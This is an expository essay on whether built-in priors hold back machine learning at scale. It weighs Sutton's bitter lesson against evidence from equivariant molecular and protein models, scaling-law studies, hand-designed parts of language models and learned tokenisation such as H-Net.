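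Sutton has not softened this position since. According to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), Sutton considers language models a "dead end" for reaching superintelligence and set out a different route in a May 2026 lecture. Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two call synthetic data "a big mistake".

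Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "human knowledge". Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a hard reading of Sutton's essay, that scale is all anyone needs, from a soft one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. Rogers then asks whose knowledge is involved. In Sutton's examples from chess and speech, the knowledge belonged to the researchers, who deliberately chose and added each piece. The knowledge in a language model's training text belongs to millions of writers, and the model's designers have read almost none of that text.

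## Built-in symmetry in models of proteins and molecules

Rotating a molecule does not change how it behaves. This fact can be written in one line of mathematics, whereas nobody could list all the knowledge in a language model's training text. It is also exact, while most priors about chess or photographs are only roughly true, so building it into a network can never exclude the right answer. Doing so can still make the network slower or harder to train, and researchers disagree about whether it is worthwhile once they have plenty of data.

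### What equivariance means

Suppose a network $f$ takes the positions of a molecule's atoms, $x$, and predicts the force on each atom. The network is equivariant to rotation if, for every molecule and every rotation $g$,

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

For an equivariant network, rotating the molecule and then predicting the forces gives the same result as predicting the forces and then rotating them. Suppose the network predicts a force of (3, 1, 0) on the oxygen atom of a water molecule. A quarter turn about the vertical axis sends any arrow $(a,b,c)$ to $(-b,a,c)$, so it must predict (−1, 3, 0) for the turned molecule. A network without this constraint might predict (−1.1, 2.8, 0.1). The molecule's energy is a single number with no direction, so it should not change. Mathematicians call this special case invariance.

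Designers can build the prior of rotational symmetry into the architecture. They can feed the network only distances and angles, which don't change when the molecule rotates, or they can give it internal vectors that rotate with the molecule and allow only operations that preserve this behavior. Alternatively, they can leave the architecture unconstrained and train the network on randomly rotated copies of each molecule, which is a form of data augmentation. They can also add a penalty to the objective for wrong predictions on rotated copies.

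### Protein folding, from AlphaFold 2 to SimpleFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which won the main protein-folding contest in 2020, predicts this shape from the order of the residues. Its designers built a lot of knowledge about biology and geometry into it.

The program first looks up related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to mutate together, the residues there probably touch in the folded protein. For every pair of residues, the network also keeps a list of numbers that comes to reflect how the two lie relative to each other, called the pair representation.

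Operations called triangle updates push these lists towards agreement. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. The network therefore revises its list for A and C using its lists for A–B and B–C, and does this for every possible B. In simplified form, one of these updates is

$$z_{ij}\leftarrow z_{ij}+W\sum_k a_{ik}\odot b_{jk}$$

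where $z_{ij}$ is the list for residues $i$ and $j$, the network computes $a$ and $b$ from the current lists, $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The designers chose which lists to combine and left the contents of the lists to training. The work grows with the cube of the protein's length, so a protein twice as long takes eight times as much.

The last part of AlphaFold 2 places the residues in space. It gives each residue its own set of axes and uses a geometric form of attention that depends on distances between points attached to those axes. Rotating the whole protein does not change these distances, so the predicted structure rotates with it.

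*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presented a successor that also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. It generates a structure by starting from random atom positions and removing the noise step by step. The denoising part works directly on atom coordinates and no longer needs the residues' own axes, according to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*. The designers dropped equivariance and trained on randomly rotated structures instead. They kept the pair representation and the triangle updates. They also kept the alignments but gave them a smaller role, with only four network blocks to process them, as *Analysing protein complexes in plant science* describes.

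Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, went much further. Their program, built at Apple, has no alignments, pair representation, triangle updates or equivariant layers. It consists of standard transformer blocks. In training, they mix a known structure $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,\epsilon$$

and train the network to predict $x-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the structure. To fold a new protein, the program starts from pure noise and moves the atoms in small steps, mostly along the predicted directions.

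SimpleFold still contains a good deal of knowledge about proteins:

- A protein language model called ESM2, which other researchers had trained on protein sequences, turns the sequence into learned features. Wang and colleagues froze its weights.
- The network averages the features of all the atoms in a residue, does most of its computation on residues, and then returns to atoms. In the atom layers, each atom can exchange information only with atoms in nearby residues along the chain.
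- Conventional chemistry software with handwritten rules supplies a reference shape for each amino acid, which helps the network tell the atoms apart.
- An extra term in the objective penalises errors in the distances between nearby atoms.
- Training rotates each structure at random.

More knowledge comes in through the training data. The largest version of SimpleFold has 3 billion weights and learned from around 9 million structures, of which only about 160,000 came from experiments. AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, a program that combines a protein language model with a pair representation, had predicted nearly all the rest, and Wang and colleagues selected these using the programs' confidence scores. SimpleFold has no triangle updates, but about 98% of the structures it learned from came from networks that did, so the people who designed those networks still influence what SimpleFold predicts.

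Wang and colleagues tested it on 183 proteins from the CAMEO22 set and 70 harder ones from CASP14, the 2020 contest. The TM-score measures how well a protein's predicted overall shape matches experiment, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Program | Alignments | Pair representation and triangle updates | Mean TM-score, CAMEO22 | Mean TM-score, CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | yes | yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
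| ESMFold | no | yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | no | no | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | no | no | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold comes close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier set but is well behind on the harder one. Its lack of alignments is a likelier explanation than its lack of triangle updates, because ESMFold has triangle updates and does slightly worse than SimpleFold on CASP14. The training method may matter too. AlphaFlow, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other researchers retrained to generate structures from noise, scored only 0.740 on CASP14 even with alignments. Wang and colleagues suggest that a benchmark with one correct answer per protein favours programs trained to give a single best guess.

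The comparison with ESMFold is still not a fair test of triangle updates, because SimpleFold is larger and learned partly from ESMFold's predictions. It shows that a standard transformer can reproduce much of what specialised networks do once those networks have generated millions of training examples. The benchmark scores don't show whether SimpleFold could have done this from the 160,000 experimental structures alone.

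Most of the field has kept triangle operations. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) builds its network around the kind of triangle update shown above. *SeedFold* (2025) identifies the width of the pair representation as the main bottleneck in current folding models and improves them by widening it, so in this case scaling up means enlarging the part that people designed. In November 2026, *Triangles Are All You Need* (Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues, 2026) still described triangle operations as core to protein models. It introduces a more efficient version whose computation grows only slightly faster than the square of the protein's length.

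In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on using language models in place of specialised networks and found a related pattern. Researchers in several fields removed structure and then put it back in another form. In one protein language model, for example, they added symbols for local three-dimensional shape to the vocabulary. Rezaee concludes that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated", which also describes SimpleFold well.

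### Scaling laws as a test of priors

Benchmark scores compare finished programs. For a claim about the long run, such as the bitter lesson, it matters more how the gap between two designs changes as both get more resources. Researchers measure this by training many versions of each design and fitting a scaling law, usually of the form

$$L(C)=F\,C^{-\gamma}$$

Here $L$ is the error on held-out data, $C$ is the computation spent on training, and $F$ and $\gamma$ are fitted numbers. The relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes. A prior that only lowers $F$ shifts the line down, reducing the error by the same factor at every value of $C$, while one that changes $\gamma$ changes the line's slope, so its effect grows or shrinks as $C$ increases.

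An invented example shows how much the exponent matters. Suppose a general model has error $4C^{-0.15}$ and a structured one has error $2C^{-0.10}$. The structured model starts with half the error but improves more slowly. The two are equal when

$$2C^{-0.10}=4C^{-0.15}\;\Rightarrow\;C^{0.05}=2\;\Rightarrow\;C=2^{20}$$

or about a million units of computation. Beyond that point the general model is better. The table also shows what happens if the structured model's exponent is 0.15 or 0.20.

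| Computation | General, $4C^{-0.15}$ | Structured, $2C^{-0.10}$ | Structured, $2C^{-0.15}$ | Structured, $2C^{-0.20}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $2^{20}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| $2^{40}$ | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.008 |

If the exponents are equal, the lines never meet. The structured model always has half the error of the general one, which needs about 100 times as much computation to match it. If the structured model has the better exponent, its advantage grows from a factor of two to a factor of eight. For built-in knowledge to eventually hold systems back, as Sutton claims, the lines would have to cross.

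### Colliding objects

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, fitted scaling laws to a simulated physics problem. Between three and ten rigid objects fall and collide, and the network predicts their next positions from their previous two. They compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one, chosen because it is otherwise very similar. Training budgets ranged from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations.

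In a separate test, they varied the number of distinct training examples while holding compute fixed at $10^{18}$ operations. With few examples, the equivariant network did much better than the standard transformer. Training the transformer on randomly transformed copies of the examples closed this gap, provided it went through the data enough times. This makes sense because a transformed copy gives the network much the same information about the symmetry as a new example.

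Augmentation did not help when data was so plentiful that the network met each example only once. The equivariant network still had about half the error at every budget. The fitted laws were

$$L_{\text{standard}}=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}},\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}}=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

If extended, these lines would cross near $10^{27}$ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested. But the 95% intervals for the exponents, 0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267, overlap almost entirely, so the lines may well be parallel. The best reading of the experiment is that the exponents are equal and symmetry gives a lasting advantage of constant size.

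That advantage might be smaller in practice. With exponents around 0.25, halving the error takes roughly 15 times as much computation. But two networks with the same theoretical number of operations could differ tenfold in actual training time, and the equivariant one used the hardware less efficiently. Slow software could therefore cancel most of the gain, at least until someone optimises it.

Even the "general" network in this study had strong priors. Brehmer and colleagues made both networks move each object as a rigid whole, which substantially improved the results. Both networks also treated the pieces of each object as an unordered set. The experiment therefore measures what symmetry under rotation, reflection and shifting adds to a system that already has several other kinds of built-in structure.

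### Forces in molecules

Chemists can calculate the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms from quantum mechanics, but the calculations are slow. Interatomic potentials are a fast substitute, and many are now neural networks trained on the results. These networks are a good test of built-in symmetry because the symmetries are known exactly and the datasets have become very large.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, compared four architectures trained in a single pass over 34 million molecules. All four repeatedly update each atom's features using information from its neighbours, but they represent geometry differently. The unconstrained network receives the raw direction to each neighbour and can use it in any way. MC-EGNN uses internal arrows that turn with the molecule. GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to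 four atoms at a time. eSEN's features describe more detailed directional patterns than a single arrow can.

| Network | Exponent for data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for computation | Error removed by tenfold computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 | 28% |
| MC-EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 | 60% |

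Here the gap in error grows with compute. On the fitted curves, the unconstrained network has 1.3 times the error of eSEN at $10^{15}$ operations and 4.4 times at $10^{17}$. eSEN also had a better slope than the unconstrained network when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours on identical hardware, so slow software doesn't explain the result. They conclude that designers should not rely on a model to learn basic symmetries, especially at scale.

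Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe the exponent as rising with the degree of equivariance, but symmetry may not be the only cause. MC-EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotational symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The exponent increases with how much detail the features can carry about the arrangement of atoms. Allowing finer directional patterns within eSEN also improved its exponent, although every version had the same symmetry. Some of the improvement probably comes from well-chosen geometric features, which a network could lack even if it is symmetric.

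The same prior helped less when it was built into the training objective instead of the architecture. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a penalty to the unconstrained network's objective, computed on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The network used data slightly more efficiently, but its exponent for computation stayed the same. Because each molecule now required six predictions, reaching a given error took about six times as much computation. When they trained on just 1% of the molecules for 100 passes, the network without rotated copies overfitted and its error stopped following the straight line. Adding rotated copies restored the exponent to its earlier value of about 0.14 but no higher, so eSEN's advantage kept growing.

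Other penalties may do better. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) trains a transformer's internal features, as well as its outputs, to respond consistently to rotation. With limited data, its energy error was 0.058 electronvolts per atom, against 0.120 for the same transformer trained with rotated copies. At 4 million molecules, the energy gap had closed, but its force predictions were still more accurate. The comparison includes no equivariant network, so it shows that this penalty can beat augmentation, but not that it can replace built-in symmetry.

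Ngo and Ravanbakhsh ran experiments that were small by industrial standards, since each model had to fit on one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. For their general-purpose model, they did not use the standard transformer, the architecture that has done best elsewhere, because it became unstable as they scaled it up on this task.

Fitted exponents can also mislead if training settings stay fixed as scale changes. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a particle physics study, shows that the best step size for updates and the best batch size (the number of examples per update) both change with the training budget. Keeping them fixed mixes the effect of scale with the effect of poor settings. Brehmer and colleagues used one batch size throughout, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh chose batch sizes on small models and did not retune them. Both results may still be right, but the tight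 error bars on the exponents don't account for this problem.

The particle-physics study also tested handcrafted inputs. Replacing physicist-designed summaries with rawer measurements lowered the error but hardly changed the exponent. A summary can discard information that the network needs and cannot recover through training, while a true symmetry does not.

### Large models that learn rotation

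*Position* (2026), a survey of machine learning in quantum chemistry, agrees with Ngo and Ravanbakhsh that equivariance changes the exponent. It cites an often-quoted result in which NequIP, an equivariant network, matched the accuracy of an earlier model with 133 training examples instead of 133,500, but notes that this was the best case, on water and ice, and that the two networks differed in more than symmetry. *Zatom-1* (2026) offers a closer comparison, testing a general transformer for molecules and materials against a rotation-equivariant version of it on the molecular tasks. The equivariant version learned faster and got better validation scores, which the paper presents as evidence against a growing belief, encouraged by AlphaFold 3, that equivariance isn't worth the trouble.

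*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that equivariant networks often need careful tuning and can be hard to train at scale, and that engineers' time is often scarcer than computation. General transformers benefit from years of work on standard software and chips.

In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a nearly unmodified language-model architecture on the raw atomic coordinates of 4 million molecules. They compared their largest model, which had a billion weights, with an eSEN of 6 million weights trained on the same data with the same number of operations. The transformer's accuracy was competitive, and it trained and ran faster.

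It had also learned a lot of physics. When the team rotated a molecule, the predicted forces turned with it almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means identical directions). In the early layers, attention between two atoms fell off roughly with the square of their distance, as electrical forces do. Attention dropped away at around 6 to 12 ångströms, which is where designers of conventional networks usually cut off the exchange of information between atoms.

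This result is hard to reconcile with the growing gap that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh predict, since their data came from the same collection of molecules and eSEN was their best network. The most likely explanation is that their unconstrained network was a poor example of general methods. Kreiman and colleagues also used an extra training stage, in which the model first learned to predict coarse, rounded versions of positions, forces and energies. But they compared the transformer with eSEN at only one budget. Their model's error fell predictably with scale, but they don't report how fast eSEN's would have fallen. The two models may therefore perform about equally at every scale, or one may be better at small scales and the other at large ones.

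*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for leaving rotational symmetry out of the architecture. Its largest model, with 730 million weights, nearly matched the best equivariant model at identifying stable materials (0.924 against 0.925 on the main score) and predicted crystal vibrations better. A smaller version trained on drug-like molecules had the lowest energy errors on all seven test sets and the lowest force errors on five. It needed three times as many passes through the data as eSEN, but probably about the same total computation, because each pass took less.

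Of the three patterns in the invented example, Brehmer and colleagues support parallel lines, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh support diverging ones. Kreiman, Bigi and their colleagues show that a general network can match an equivariant one, as it would at the point where the lines cross, but neither team measured the lines on both sides of such a point. The evidence so far shows that a large model can do without exact symmetry, but it doesn't show that exact symmetry holds large models back.

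Models without built-in symmetry are not guaranteed to respect it. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) checked many published models for symmetry errors. Nearly all the models with built-in rotational symmetry scored close to 1, while the unconstrained ones scored near 0. This is compatible with the high similarity that Kreiman and colleagues found, since forces can point in almost the right direction and still fail a strict check. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) found that larger unconstrained models had smaller prediction and symmetry errors for every dataset and quantity it tested. Random rotations reduce the remaining symmetry error slowly. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rotated copies, so reducing it tenfold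 takes a hundred times as many.

Small symmetry errors can have visible effects. Titanium atoms can form a highly symmetric crystal that is unstable at low temperatures. In an equivariant model, the forces on the atoms cancel exactly, so the crystal stays as it is. In the model of Bigi and colleagues, slight errors disturb the crystal, and it shifts into a more stable arrangement. This may be useful when searching for stable materials, but not when studying the original crystal. Users can correct this by removing the part of the forces that breaks the symmetry, and they can make many other predictions more symmetric by averaging over a set of rotations.

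Bigi and colleagues also estimated which symmetries a network can learn at all. They assumed that it needs an example for every difference of about 0.1 ångström. An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere, so covering its positions takes

$$\frac{4\pi\,(4)^2}{(0.1)^2}\approx 20{,}000$$

rotated copies. That is feasible, especially since a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms facing different ways. Reflection needs just two copies. Shifting a molecule through unlimited space would need infinitely many. Listing 30 neighbouring atoms in every possible order would need 30!, or about $3\times10^{32}$.

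This explains why even "unconstrained" networks almost always ignore the order in which a file lists the atoms. Kreiman and colleagues deliberately gave their transformer an artificial ordering of the atoms, and it learned to ignore that ordering almost completely. Shuffling the atoms changed the predicted energy by less than 5% of the model's ordinary error. This result conflicts with the claim in *Position* that models without this symmetry fail entirely. A network evidently doesn't need to see every ordering, so the count of 30! greatly overstates the difficulty.

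Kreiman and colleagues still recommend building in this symmetry because it is easy to do. A network that treats all atoms alike and adds up their contributions gets the same total whatever order the atoms are in, with no special operations. Designers are now divided over building in rotational symmetry, more because it takes extra computation than because of any difficulty in learning it.

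## What people still fix by hand in a language model

People still fix much of a language model by hand, even though text has no exact symmetry like that of a rotated molecule. They usually do this to save computation or keep training stable, and every such choice is also a prior.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fairly typical design. Solar Open 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained weights. It is a transformer with 48 layers and 250 billion weights. The table lists the main choices in a model of this kind, from how it takes in text to how training works.

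| Part | What it assumes | Hard or soft prior | Learned replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | Frequent strings make good units in any context | Hard for the units, but any text remains possible | Yes, in models of up to about 8 billion weights |
| Position encoding | The distance between two tokens matters, not their absolute place | Hard within a layer | Yes, but most designers gave it up |
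| Left-to-right mask | What comes before is enough to predict what comes next | Hard | None in common use |
| Attention | Any earlier token may matter, depending on its content | Soft | Machine-designed variants, covered later |
| Residual connections | Each layer should revise its input, not replace it | Soft | Learned weights on earlier layers |
| Depth | Every token needs the same number of steps | Hard | Partial |
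| Expert routing | A few specialised parts are enough for each token | Hard limit on the number | Training already makes the choice |
| Next-token objective | A bit of predictability is worth the same everywhere | Soft | None in common use |
| Optimiser | Depends on the update rule | Soft | Discovered update rules, covered in the next section |

### From position encoding to optimiser

Attention has no built-in notion of order. Without extra information or a mask, it would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same set of words. GPT-2, in 2019, learned a list of numbers for each position, much as the Vision Transformer does for patches. Most recent open models use a formula that people wrote, called rotary position encoding. It turns each query and key through an angle proportional to its position. When a token at position $m$ looks up one at position $n$, the match between them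 is

$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{n\theta}\,k)=q\cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

where $R_\alpha$ is a rotation through the angle $\alpha$. Only the distance $n-m$ is left, so the same query and key five tokens apart match equally well at the start and the end of a document. In this case designers went from a learned part back to a handmade one, partly because a learned list has no entry for positions beyond the longest text in training. Some models now leave position encoding out of some layers, since the mask already gives the network clues about order.

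The mask sets every attention weight on a later token to zero. Without it, a network learning to predict the next word could copy that word from its input. Diffusion language models drop the fixed order and fill in many positions at once over several rounds. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) mentions one that does this to generate text faster. People still write the procedure for these rounds.

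Full attention is a weak assumption about language, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, so designers look for savings. In Solar Open 2, 64 sets of queries share eight sets of keys and values. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, uses full attention in only one layer out of four. The other layers compress all the text so far into a memory of fixed size, which is a stronger assumption because some details will not fit.

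With residual connections, a layer that computes $f(x)$ passes on $x+f(x)$. A layer with small weights therefore leaves its input nearly unchanged, which favours gradual revision from layer to layer. *MuonGS* (2026) tests its methods on a model with "attention residuals", where each layer learns how much to take from each earlier layer instead of receiving a plain running total.

Expert routing divides part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This is how Solar Open 2 can use only 15 billion of its 250 billion weights per token. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) describes a small model in which a learned router assigns each of eight experts a probability, adds a bias to each score, keeps the top two, and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. If the two probabilities were 0.5 and 0.3, the experts' outputs would count for 62.5%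 and 37.5%. Training determines which expert handles what, but people choose how many experts there are and how many to use. These numbers vary a lot between models, and the one in *MuonGS* chooses seven of 64 experts and always adds one more.

People also choose how many layers a model has, and every token passes through all of them, whether it is a comma or the answer to a sum. Wang and colleagues tried sending text through the same layers four times, which gives a model more computation without more weights, but they chose the number of passes themselves.

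The main training objective for nearly all these models is to predict the next token:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t \log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, so the objective doesn't rule out any distribution over texts. It still acts as a prior because it determines which improvements count while the model is imperfect. A bit saved on predicting a comma counts as much as a bit saved on a chemical formula, though almost any user would value the second more. People also design the existing alternatives by hand. For the first 30% of training, Wang and colleagues average the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens) of four consecutive tokens and have the network predict the next four, ignoring their order, before switching to ordinary next-token prediction.

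People invented both AdamW and Muon, two rules for updating a model's weights during training. AdamW, for years the default, scales the step for each weight separately. Muon, a more recent rule, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (2026) describes Muon as widely used for mixture-of-experts large language models.

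### Byte-pair encoding

Researchers have tried harder to replace the tokeniser than any other part people still fix by hand. Nearly every current model uses a version of byte-pair encoding. A byte is a unit of computer storage with 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three.

*Pearl-Chat* (2026), an account of building a model for the Luganda language, describes the procedure, which starts with the 256 byte values as its vocabulary. It then repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a collection of text and adds the merged pair as a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, in this case 8,192.

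Suppose the collection contains only "the" six times, "then" three times and "hen" twice. The pair *h*+*e* occurs 11 times, *t*+*h* nine times and *e*+*n* five times, so the first new unit is *he*. Now *t*+*he* occurs nine times and *he*+*n* five times, so the next unit is *the*. After that, *the*+*n* occurs three times and *he*+*n* twice, so the third new unit is *then*. If merging stops here, "then" is a single token, while "hen" is *he* followed by *n*. The network receives only token numbers, and the two words have no tokens in common, so it can learn that their spellings are similar only from other text.

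Byte-pair encoding learns its tokens from data, but it chooses them by frequency, which may not be what helps prediction, and the tokens are fixed before the network's training begins. People also add rules by hand. Google's Gemma tokenisers, for example, split numbers into digits and preserve spaces. Dauncey and Wattenhofer cite these rules when they call tokeniser design "largely artisanal" in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Solar Open 2's developers also split numbers into digits, and they gave Korean extra weight in the text that determined their 196,608 tokens. By their measurements, each token covers about 24% more text than in the best global model they compared.

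Languages that nobody favoured in this way tend to need more tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same meaning took up to about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Users are charged by the token, so they pay more for these languages, and they cannot fix this without changing models. Even in a well-served language, the tokens can be odd. According to *One Byte, One Token* (2026), 64% of the tokens that the Chinese model Qwen3.8 uses for Chinese Wikipedia are single characters, and the tokeniser often splits a word into several fragments.

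### H-Net puts the cutting inside the network

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduces H-Net, a network that reads bytes and learns where to split them into chunks while it learns to predict text.

A small encoder first turns each byte into a list of numbers that reflects the byte and what came before it. From the list at position $t$ the network computes a query $q_t$, and from the previous one a key $k_{t-1}$. The probability of a boundary at $t$ depends on the cosine similarity between them, which can be as low as −1 for opposite directions:

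$$p_t=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\cos(q_t,k_{t-1})\bigr)$$

The network starts a new chunk wherever $p_t$ is at least 0.5. A similarity of 0.8 gives $p=\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.1$, so the current chunk continues. A similarity of −0.2 gives $p=\tfrac12(1+0.2)=0.6$, so a new chunk begins.

Only the lists at the boundaries go on to the main network, an ordinary transformer that holds most of the weights. It processes them just as it would process tokens. Its outputs $\hat z$ then pass through a smoothing step,

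$$\bar z_j=P_j\,\hat z_j+(1-P_j)\,\bar z_{j-1}$$

where $P_j$ is the boundary probability of chunk $j$. For the cut above, the result is 60% the new chunk and 40% what came before. This step solves a training problem. A cut either happens or doesn't, so moving a weight slightly usually changes nothing, and gradient descent has nothing to follow. After smoothing, the output changes gradually with $p$. Finally, the network repeats each chunk's result for every byte up to the next boundary, adds back the encoder's detail, and a small decoder predicts the next byte.

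H-Net can also be nested, with a second stage that groups chunks into larger chunks. Hwang and colleagues trained all their models on the same English text with the same computation per byte. The tokenised transformer had 1.3 billion weights and the two-stage H-Net 1.6 billion. Bits per byte is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text using a model's predictions, so lower is better.

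| Model | How it cuts | Bits per byte | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | GPT-2's byte-pair tokeniser | 0.730 | 55.5% |
| H-Net variant | at spaces and similar characters, by a written rule | 0.726 | 57.1% |
| H-Net, one stage | learned | 0.728 | 56.2% |
| H-Net, two stages | learned | 0.715 | 58.2% |

The written rule did slightly better than one stage of learned cutting. The learned boundaries mostly fell at spaces, so on English the network had largely learned a rule that a person could write in a line of code. Much of H-Net's advantage over the tokeniser therefore comes from the surrounding architecture and the second stage. The same is true on program code, where the written rule scored 0.3163 bits per byte and the two-stage H-Net scored 0.3161, against 0.3376 for a tokenised transformer.

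The paper's clearest evidence that learning the boundaries helps comes from Chinese, which is a better test because it has no spaces between words. On a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the two-stage H-Net scored 66.3%, compared with 62.9% for the variant that cuts at spaces and 59.9% for a transformer with the Llama 3 tokeniser. The variant that cuts at spaces had the worst bits per byte of the three, at 0.748, compared with 0.740 for the transformer and 0.703 for H-Net.

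On human DNA, H-Net needed about 3.6 times less training data to match a network that read one base pair at a time. This supports grouping the input, although H-Net had about twice as many weights. The experiment did not compare H-Net with byte-pair encoding.

### Can bits per byte compare tokenisers?

Researchers use bits per byte because they believe that it treats all tokenisers alike. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that it does not. They consider an untrained model that gives every token in its vocabulary of size $V$ the same probability. Its score is

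$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}\times\log_2 V$$

An untrained byte model that gives every byte equal probability scores $\log_2 256=8$ bits per byte, where lower is better. GPT-2's tokeniser has 50,257 tokens, which cover about 4.6 bytes each in the English text that Hwang and colleagues used. An untrained model that gives each of these tokens equal probability therefore scores much better, at about $\log_2(50{,}257)/4.6\approx15.6/4.6\approx3.4$ bits per byte. The difference measures the prior in the tokeniser, which makes common strings of letters much more probable than random ones.

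Schaeffer and Koyejo also looked at models that other researchers had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenisers. Bits per byte barely predicted how well these models did on four standard tests, with correlations between +0.02 and −0.30. The accuracy column in the table above is therefore better evidence for H-Net than bits per byte. The head start does fit Hwang and colleagues' observation that H-Nets began behind the tokenised transformer and overtook it later, which the two-stage version did after 30 billion bytes.

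Careless measurement can cause larger errors. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compares a byte-pair model with one that groups every four bytes. When both models predicted the same spans of text, the byte-pair model scored 0.600 bits per byte on code (lower is better). On passages longer than it was trained for, it scored 0.843, which would have made the other model look better.

### The choices H-Net brings in

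H-Net's designers removed the vocabulary but made several new choices. One was a similarity formula that places boundaries where neighbouring lists of numbers differ, on the assumption that meaning shifts there. This prior is soft because training can shape the queries and keys until "similar" means whatever helps prediction.

They also chose how much to compress. Left alone, the network might keep nearly every byte, which wastes computation, or throw away too much. They therefore added a penalty to the objective:

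$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{N}{N-1}\bigl((N-1)FG+(1-F)(1-G)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the share of bytes where the network cuts, $G$ is the average boundary probability, and $N$ is the target number of bytes per chunk. With $N=6$, the penalty is 1 when $F$ and $G$ are both one sixth and 1.8 when both are one half. Its weight in the objective is only 0.03, so it influences the network only weakly. The one-stage models with a target of six produced chunks of about 4.8 bytes, close to the 4.6 of GPT-2's tokeniser.

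The model cannot learn the target ratio from data, because the prediction objective does not account for computation. Someone has to decide how much processor time an improvement in prediction justifies. The ratio is a crude way of stating that decision, and every later version has kept some form of it.

### Later work on where to cut

Dauncey and Wattenhofer published a different way of learning boundaries in February 2026. Their network cuts at random, with probabilities it computes from the bytes so far, and reinforcement learning makes successful cuts more likely. A cut earns credit when the full network predicts the following bytes better than a rough guess from its early layers does. The credit shrinks by 1% with each further byte, since a cut affects distant bytes less. The network learned to cut at spaces without a similarity formula or any hint about words.

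In a network of 147 million weights, these learned cuts gave 1.297 bits per byte, while cuts copied from a byte-pair tokeniser gave 1.299 in the same architecture. All these models predict bytes, so Schaeffer and Koyejo's objection doesn't apply. The difference is smaller than the standard error of 0.003, so the network matched byte-pair encoding without being given its boundaries but did not clearly beat it. A simpler variant that ignores where the previous cuts fell reached 1.280. The researchers still set the target of one cut per five bytes, because without it the network would cut after every byte.

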